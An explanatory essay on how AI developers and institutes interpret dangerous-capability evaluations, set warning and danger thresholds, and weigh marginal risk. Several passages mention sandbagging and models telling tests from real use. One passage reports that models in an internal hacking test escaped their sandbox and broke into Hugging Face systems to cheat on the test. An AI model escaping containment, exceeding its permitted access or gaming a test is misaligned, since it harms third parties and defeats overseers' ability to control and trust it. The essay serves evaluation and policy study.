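# Interpreting ambiguous dangerous-capability evaluations and setting thresholds for action

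## What do dangerous-capability tests measure, and what are thresholds for?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a model and often during its training. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers mostly look at three ways a model might contribute to harm on that scale: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out or assisting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research until safety work cannot keep pace.

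Developers need tests because they cannot tell from a new model's design what it will be able to do. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster that nobody had planned. Developers use thresholds to decide in advance which precautions a given level of ability calls for.

### Four kinds of test

The obvious way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be to give it to determined people with no relevant training, along with basic equipment, and tell them to make and release a weapon. Their success could then be compared with that of a group who had only textbooks and a search engine. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this experiment as an ideal that nobody can carry out. Every real test is a substitute for it, and these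 substitutes differ in cost and in how closely they approximate it.

Knowledge questions need the fewest resources to run, because a computer can mark hundreds of answers without human help. A harmless example might describe a procedure for growing baker's yeast with one step wrong and ask the model to pick the right correction from four options. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* calls automated tests like these "broad but shallow". The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, uses them mainly to decide where to investigate further.

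Other tests give a task to an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can run programs, look at the results and try again. Some tasks are harmless, such as those in the benchmark SWE-bench, where the agent must repair real faults in open-source software. For cyberattacks, the usual task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, cautions that such exercises cover only limited aspects of a real attack.

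Then there is probing by experts, or red-teaming. A plant scientist might spend an afternoon with the model on a tray of orchid seedlings that keep going mouldy, sending photographs, challenging bad advice and rewording the question when the first answer is useless. What comes out is a specialist's judgement, not a percentage. (The same word also covers attempts to break a model's safeguards, which is a different exercise: it tells a developer how well the locks hold, where the orchid session is about what lies behind them.)

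Uplift trials come closest to the ideal experiment. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. The organisers randomly assign beginners to two groups, give both groups the internet and one of them the model too, and count how many people in each complete a task such as making a harmless laboratory bacterium glow green. These trials still match the real threat only loosely, and their results can overstate or understate it. Participants get a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which an attacker would have to find alone. A trial that finds no difference may have had too few participants. Because trials are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them occasionally to gauge the general state of the technology, rather than for every new model.

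None of the four methods is sufficient on its own. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested 16 models in its first year using a mix of methods, reasoning that "there is no one test which is the test".

### From a score to a decision

A developer has to infer from a test score what the model can do, then what harm that ability would make possible in the world, then how much of that harm would remain with safeguards in place, and then decide what to do. People who agree on the score can disagree at any of these steps.

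If a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions on laboratory procedures, that score may overstate or understate its ability. The score is too high if the model is reciting answers because the questions, or close variants of them, were in its training data. It is too low if the model refused some questions, lacked a tool that any real user would have, or did badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Testers can correct most of these problems through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training or more computing time to get a model to show its full ability. They commonly test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, because a determined user can often get around an ordinary version's refusals. Testers have to judge how much effort to put into elicitation. Anthropic (2023), in its first safety policy, counted a model as dangerous if it could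 do the dangerous thing either as it was or after extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its training.

The step from ability to harm is the hardest to check. Knowing how to do something in a laboratory matters only if lack of that knowledge was what held attackers back, and experts disagree about that. The Frontier Model Forum names the quantities that a fuller estimate would combine, and one simple way to combine them is

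added attacks per year = N × q × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of people in a position to attempt an attack, q the share of them who would try in a given year, and p₀ and p₁ their chances of success without the model and with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people are in such a position and one in a hundred tries. If the model raises their chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, the result is 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one a decade. An uplift trial bears only on the bracket, and only for a harmless substitute task. N and q come from expert guesswork, and the formula leaves out anyone whom the model itself encourages to try. As of 2025, the Forum found no consensus on how to make such estimates.

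OpenAI's early policy graded each model twice, before and after safeguards were added. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes inherent risk from residual risk. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring use automatically, and checking who holds an account. Others protect the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. Effective safeguards of the first kind therefore keep residual risk low only as long as nobody steals the weights.

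Two companies with the same test results and the same estimate of residual risk could still act differently, with one releasing its model while the other waits. Google DeepMind's 2026 policy allows the company to consider what other firms have already released, since another model adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic ruled out that reasoning when it set its safety levels in 2023, because it feared a race to the bottom.

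### Ruling out and ruling in

Tests also differ in whether a pass or a fail is good evidence. Failing a rule-out test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but passing it need not show that the model has it. The written part of a driving exam is a rule-out test. Someone who cannot recognise a stop sign cannot safely drive a lorry, but someone with full marks may never have sat in one. Passing a rule-in test is good evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, just as driving a lorry across town is good evidence that someone can drive one.

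An invented example shows how failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. They give it a test that 98% of models with the ability would pass, but that 60% of models without it would also pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about half a percent. If it passes, the chance rises to only about 15%.

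Most existing tests are rule-out tests because, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, a test that is quick, cheap and safe to run is almost bound to be easier than the real task. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives two conditions for using a task this way. The task must be a prerequisite for the dangerous ability, so that a model unable to do it very likely lacks the ability. The model must also still fail after an elicitation effort as serious as a malicious actor with full access to the weights might make.

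A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated rule-out test is no longer useful, because every new model passes and testers learn little from a pass. They then have to use a harder test, which is usually slower. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can compare a new model with older ones on automated question sets within days. Testing for the specific skills that experts think hold attackers back takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and simulating large parts of an attack is far more demanding than either. Developers usually move on to more demanding tests only when they must.

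### If-then commitments and the two thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of capability or risk to safeguards. It is based on the if-then commitment: if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a model could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights.

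Much of the appeal of thresholds is political. People who expect models with dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because the second group believes it will require little beyond testing. If the forecasts are reasonably accurate, the commitment also gives security teams a date to work towards.

The "if" in such a commitment is a danger threshold, the level of ability at which a model could cause or enable severe harm unless strong safeguards are in place. A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed this threshold may act too late, because good safeguards can take months to build and models keep improving between rounds of tests. The developer therefore also chooses a lower warning threshold, so that crossing it leaves time to prepare. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin, which covers growth in ability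 and measurement error. The lead time is the time needed to notice a crossing, confirm it and put safeguards in place.

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish such a policy, crediting the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The policy defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. "Warning sign" tests were meant to trigger slightly below level 3, with the margin measured in training compute. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, a unilateral commitment that it dropped in 2026.

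OpenAI (2023) followed in December with four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy), each rated low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, "medium" meant that a model gave real help to existing experts, and "high" meant that it let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat. The company would release a model only if it was rated medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it was rated high or below. OpenAI relied on forecasts of how each risk would grow to give it lead time.

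Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, sets danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route. The company also planned "early warning evaluations", which a model should pass at least one round of testing before it reaches a critical level. In March 2024, researchers at the company had published one of the first broad batteries of dangerous-capability tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024). They tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and running copies of oneself) and reasoning about themselves, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capability. Many other firms have since written their own policies, and METR's *Common Elements of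 Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies.

The danger threshold and the warning threshold depend on different things. The danger threshold depends on what attackers lack and how good society's defences are, whether or not anyone has a test for it. It should move when those conditions change, for instance when a vaccine arrives, but not because a model has come close to it. The warning threshold is part of the testing programme, and its place depends on how noisy the tests are, how fast models improve and how long safeguards take. A false alarm takes up some weeks of expert time and perhaps brings in some safeguards before they are needed, whereas a missed alarm may leave a dangerous model with no safeguards at all. So it makes sense for weak evidence, such as a model passing a rule-out test, to trigger the warning, and for the developer to adjust the threshold afterwards. Google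 DeepMind's 2026 policy provides for this. When a model crosses an "alert threshold", the company investigates, and it may reset the alert if the model proves to be far from the critical level.

The 2026 policy also has "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below the critical ones. They mark smaller harms rather than the approach of a large one, so they are not alert thresholds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated by Google DeepMind in April 2026) presents them as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner.

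A model can sit between the two thresholds for some time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the uplift that the critical level requires, according to the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces from Google's model card (the report on a model's tests, which other developers call a system card). The same had been true of the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Under METR's template, developers would publish a score for each end of this gap: one below which they feel confident that the model is not dangerous, and their best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. People argue about the scores that fall between these two.

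## How can one result mean both "harmless now" and "catastrophe later"?

Suppose a model answers 70% of a hard set of laboratory questions correctly, which is above the developer's warning threshold but below the score the developer estimates a dangerous model would get. One analyst calls the model harmless and another says catastrophe is near. Both may be right if the first is describing this year's model and the second is describing its replacement. Or they may disagree about what the 70% shows today, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Further tests of the same model can help with a disagreement about today, but they help much less with one about next year, which depends on how fast models improve.

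### When both readings are true

Say the developer's last three models scored 30%, 50% and 70%, and a dangerous model would score about 90%. The current model is harmless, but the next one may well not be. The developer needs to know whether it can finish building safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. If safeguards take eight months to build and the next model is due in six, the current model's harmlessness is no reason to delay work on them.

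A model can also become more dangerous after release without further work by its developer. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing such a model with existing tools on release day does not settle how much harm it could do later, because other people can train it further and weaken its protections.

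In February 2026 Anthropic reported that studies in real laboratories take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A finding of "no measurable help" may therefore be sound but apply to a model that its developer has already replaced.

People with opposite expectations about the future can still interpret the present in the same way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. *AI 2027*, a scenario written by a group of forecasters, describes AI soon taking over AI research. In a joint 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups agreed that AI would behave broadly like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything people can do. Three of the forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033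 and 2035 for that point, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

### When only one reading can be right

Analysts who disagree about today's model may disagree about the test itself. A low score could be wrong because the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

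A high score could mislead because the test was easier than the real task. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this is very little evidence about whether it could practise law, since the exam rewards recall of subject matter and lawyers spend most of their time on other work. They also describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on suspicions doctors already had.

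Nearly everyone accepts that this gap exists. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evaluation gap", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about multiple-choice exams. People disagree about how large it is. In the Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* forecasters accept that scores overstate usefulness but still treat some sets of research and software tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could saturate those tests even if the job itself remained hard to automate.

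Two analysts can also agree about a model's ability but disagree about what stands between that ability and harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular person or group could cause a particular harm. The ladder is the money, skill, equipment and materials they already have, and a model adds rungs to it. The same rungs might get a state laboratory over the gate but leave a beginner far below it, so an analyst thinking of a beginner will worry less than one thinking of a trained virologist. In biology, many of the missing rungs are physical, so a large gain in writing laboratory protocols can come with no significant gain in carrying them out.

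Computer attacks have fewer physical steps, so a model being tested for hacking ability may be able to use it in the real world without human help. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

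The remaining source of disagreement is the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the model with. In the invented case above, people make 100 attempts a year at an attack, and a new model raises their chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, adding one successful attack a decade. That calculation uses a search engine as the baseline. If models already on the market give a chance of 8 in 10,000, an analyst who uses them as the baseline would be equally correct to say that the new model adds only one successful attack every 33 years.

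### What a pass is worth

Disputes about the test come down largely to two guesses: how often a dangerous model would pass it, and how often a safe one would. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them with whatever the analyst believed beforehand:

odds after the result = odds before × (share of dangerous models that would get this result ÷ share of safe models that would)

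Failing a rule-out test is much stronger evidence of safety than passing it is of danger. In an illustrative case with figures close to those used earlier, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones pass the test. That means 95 dangerous models and 540 safe ones pass, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 15%. The remaining 5 dangerous models and 360 safe ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.4%.

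A pass is little cause for alarm because most of the models that pass are safe. Making the test more sensitive would not help, because even if every dangerous model passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous only to 15.6%. A pass is alarming only if safe models rarely pass. If 5% of the 900 safe models pass, along with 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, a pass raises the probability from 10% to 68%, and a failure lowers it to 0.6%.

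The meaning of a result depends as much on the starting belief about whether the model is dangerous as on the test. In the table, 60% of safe models pass the easy test and 5% pass the hard one, while 95% of dangerous models pass each test.

| Probability beforehand | Passes easy test | Fails easy test | Passes hard test | Fails hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.4% | 68% | 0.6% |
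| 50% | 61% | 11% | 95% | 5% |

Two people can see the same pass on the easy test, reason without error, and end up at 1.6% and 61%. Even a very accurate test does not always settle the question. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a medical test that errs once in 10,000 times, yet a positive result leaves only a 9% chance that the patient is ill. That figure follows if about one person in 100,000 has the disease.

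Running more easy tests helps less when a model passes them all for the same reason. Five independent passes would raise a 10% probability to just over half. But a model with broad textbook knowledge may pass all five because of that knowledge, and then the last four passes add almost nothing.

Doctors can measure a test's error rates on patients whose illness they have confirmed in some other way. AI testers have no comparable set of confirmed dangerous models, so they have to estimate figures like 95% and 60% by judgement, and people who disagree about the test will disagree about these estimates. Someone who suspects that models hide their ability will lower the 95%, the chance that a model with the dangerous ability passes the easy test. If that chance is 70%, a failure leaves the probability that the model has the ability at 7.7% instead of 1.4%, which is much less reassuring. Someone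 who thinks the test is much easier than the real task will raise the 60%, the chance that a model without the ability passes. If that chance is 90%, nearly every model passes, and a pass raises the probability only from 10% to 10.5%. Obstacles and baselines affect how much harm would follow if the model did have the ability, but not these two estimates.

Clean results can be weak evidence as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. Suppose testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful answer. The worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce this result, so a 10% suspicion that they are testing the worse model should fall only to about 8%. By the same formula, they would need roughly 6,000 clean prompts for evidence of 20 to 1 in favor of the better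 model.

### The case for counting only added risk

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that there is a large gap between a model's ability in a test and harm in the world. They accept that the bioweapons risk is real and that terrorists will find some use for language models. But information about such weapons is already online, so they regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment should work as well against attackers who use chatbots as they do against those who use libraries.

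Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can train misuse out of a model, because a fraudster and a shop may both ask for a persuasive email, and the request may not show which of them is asking. So they would put most defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browser security and the screening of laboratory orders.

Their argument about slow adoption does not cover attackers. Companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, while a criminal can start using it the same day. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also from the Knight Institute, acknowledges this and bases its argument on the balance between attack and defence. For example, programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders now use them routinely. The paper concedes that AI could upset this balance for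 a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, turns this outlook into a procedure. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask an analyst to name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and then show what the model adds. The analyst should also judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found steps missing from most of them. They note that a study with a missing step isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show an increase in risk on its own.

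Comparing the risk with AI to the risk without it is a sensible way to interpret an impressive score, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers base their calculations on this comparison. But it suits some risks better than others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favour it where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. Even there, they want the increase measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from sharks. An AI system that escapes human control would be a new danger, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that this kind of scenario has no baseline without AI.

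A more serious difficulty is that the baseline can move. In the invented example, the new model added 3 successes per 10,000 attempts to what existing models allowed. Suppose each of the next five models does the same. Each adds one attack every 33 years to its predecessor's total, which may seem tolerable, but by the fifth, AI as a whole is adding one every four years. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

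At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, one of them, allowed for this only in an extreme emergency in 2023, but broadened the provision in October 2024. Williams and colleagues point out that an aircraft maker could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport rules do use a comparison, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. That requirement gets stricter as safety improves, whereas comparison with the rival that has the weakest safeguards lets standards fall.

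A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would stop the drift. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says this approach offers consistency but could hinder development, depending on what other developers do. Most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. An analyst who dismisses a high score because the model "adds nothing new" is therefore often guessing, as much as one who treats the score as proof of danger.

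### The case for acting before the proof arrives

Bengio, Clare and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, start from an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and the dilemma favours early action only if decisive evidence tends to come too late and a needless precaution does less harm than a missed danger.

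Anthropic's experience supports the claim about lateness. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity", and the results were still ambiguous after a long laboratory trial that it supported. Anthropic put the safeguards in place anyway, as did several developers in 2025 when they could not rule out that new models would help beginners make weapons. But Anthropic admitted that the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

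Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce the uncertainty first. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Either it was on course or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous things that nobody intended, as "speculative" in the same sense, because research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both giving such risks a low priority and declining to prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. The asteroid comparison also makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is, because astronomers had seven years to measure a single object, while AI testers have to start again with every new model.

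In practice, the two outlooks differ more on bans than on warning thresholds. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a measure if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. A developer that adds safeguards to its own model after an ambiguous test does little of this. Both sides could also support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

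### What would favour each outlook

Higher test scores will not show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the *AI 2027* forecasters are right, because in 2025 both sides expected models to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. A year without a catastrophic attack is not much better evidence. If AI were adding one such attack per decade, about nine years in ten would still pass without one.

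Trials of whole tasks would be more informative, especially if researchers repeated them with each generation of models. If scores on the component skills kept rising while beginners with the newest model did no better at the complete task than beginners with a search engine, that would be good evidence that the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real and durable. Their view would also gain support if strong models became freely available and defenders still fixed flaws faster than attackers could use them. The opposite view would gain support if success at whole tasks began to follow soon after success at the parts, or if a trial found no effect with one model and a large effect with its successor.

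The break-in at Hugging Face supports early action, at least for cyberattacks, because a test of ability caused real damage before anyone had finished interpreting the score. The aftermath also lends some support to the other side, since Hugging Face reported, according to CSIS, that it used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion in hours instead of days.

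## When does a low score show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

A model's failure on a rule-out test is good evidence of safety only if nearly every dangerous model would have passed. Developers cannot measure this directly, so a developer that relies on a low score has to argue for it. This inability argument concludes that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The developer must show that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real danger, that the testers elicited the model's full ability, and that the test set-up did not cause the failures.

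### A worked argument for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, a form they borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The template starts from the broad claim that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk and splits it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

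For attacks that resemble past ones, the developer can list the routes to harm and test them. For attacks nobody has thought of yet, the template relies instead on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might occur before monitoring detects it, and that a developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

Each listed route consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer should test at least the easiest routes, since a model that cannot help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one.

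Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, they measure how non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices score with only an internet search. The developer then claims that the model does not lift a non-expert to an apprentice's level. Any step in this argument can fail, and the template asks the developer to write down how.

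| Part of the argument | What the developer claims | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | The list includes the easiest dangerous attacks | Research on threats, outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Practice tasks | A model that could help a real attacker would pass | Scores of people at different skill levels | The developer picks tasks its model does badly on |
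| Results | The model stayed below the pass mark | Test records, independent review | The test software had a fault |
| Elicitation | The testers saw the model's full ability | Further training, records of what testers tried | Attackers have better training data, or the model held back |

The claim about elicitation is especially hard to support because testers can always try something else. Goemans and colleagues let the standard depend on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the concern is a novice, but for a state, testers should give the model tools, train it further on examples of the task, and stop only when more work brings little improvement. Even then, a state may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training material than anything the testers have.

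The template treats each claim as true or false, although its authors would have liked to attach probabilities. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four claims in the table, and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a formal assurance method to an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it hard to quantify how much confidence the argument deserved.

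### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model tries a task 30 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate were 10%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a rate of 10% is only just implausible. After n independent attempts with no success, the highest rate p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, solves

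(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 failures, the success rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 failures, about 1%. The shortcut overshoots when n is small. It gives 30% after ten failures and 60% after five, while the exact equation gives 26% and 45%.

Many attackers can try again, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a good chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 88% for 20 attempts at 10% each, and 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each. Such attempts can be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, put the average cost of a run at about $10, even with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At that price, 100 attempts cost about $1,000.

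This puts testers at a disadvantage. To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, they must lower the upper bound on the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%. That takes 6,000 failures in a row, which would cost roughly $60,000 for a single task. Researchers usually make far fewer attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts at each. Five attempts are enough to compare models across the whole set, but a model that fails one task five times could still have a 45% success rate on it.

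The calculation overstates the risk from some attacks, because an attacker may not get 100 attempts. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure may waste months. Testers can also learn from how far a model got. AISI scores The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, by how many of its 32 steps the model completes. A count of completed attacks would give zero both to a model that never gets past step 5 and to one that stalls at step 31, even though the first is far from success and the second may need only a little more luck.

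The 3/n rule also assumes the attempts are independent. If the model lacks a tool it needs, every attempt will fail for the same reason, and 300 failures will provide little more evidence than one.

### What more effort brings out

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put elicitation techniques on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power would be needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with a web browser as a model trained with C′ does without one, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

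Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, meaning that they improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many had a gain above 20. One team taught a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing power to train, on some tests of facts and arithmetic. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests and needed no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing power to produce. Having a model write 100 solutions to a problem and a trained checker pick the best had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test. An "agent" scaffold, a program that lets copies of a model divide the work and learn from mistakes, had a gain above 10 on a programming test.

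When a technique needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Much of this work would therefore have fallen within the 1% allowance in Anthropic's first safety policy, and many people who could never have trained the model could have afforded it.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, many of the numbers are lower limits, and a gain on arithmetic may not carry over to other tasks. The figures also date from a time when models reasoned step by step only if asked. Current models do so by default, so testers now gain little by asking for it.

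More recent measurements have focused on how long testers let a model work. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimated the length of cyber task, in skilled-human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that none of the models they tried could complete the attack.

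An attacker needs little skill to get this extra performance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication.

Testers sometimes keep the token budget low on purpose. UK AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models succeed so often that testers cannot calculate a time horizon. The cap lets testers compare models, but it understates what all of them can do. A score obtained under such a cap is useful for tracking progress, but it is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

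Extra computing raises scores much more on some tests than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well above the levels usual in published tests, the average score rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied a great deal between models. On two sets of programming tasks, where the usual budgets were already large, the gain was about one point or less. On a set of medical conversations, it was 0.3 points, even though the usual budget was tiny.

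Telling a model whether its answers are right can also raise its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added about 9 points without this feedback and 25 points with it. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, so a cyber test that withholds this information may understate what an attacker could achieve.

Testers can check for this problem by plotting the score against the budget to see whether it is still rising when the budget runs out. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, scores were still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so they are lower limits on what the models can do. A flat curve is better evidence of inability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones well before its budget ran out, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. But a missing tool or a badly designed scaffold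 can also flatten the curve. Because newer models generally gain more from large budgets than older ones, a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

### When the set-up fails instead of the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a fault of this kind. Anthropic's software for testing models on automated research tasks limited them to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even when they could handle a million. After finding the error, the company reran the tests on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and updated its scores, but none of the company's conclusions changed. By then, recent models were above the thresholds on almost all of these tasks, so Anthropic had stopped treating the tasks as evidence of inability. The same fault could have been serious a year or two earlier, when a slightly low score might have decided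 whether Anthropic judged a model to lack the ability.

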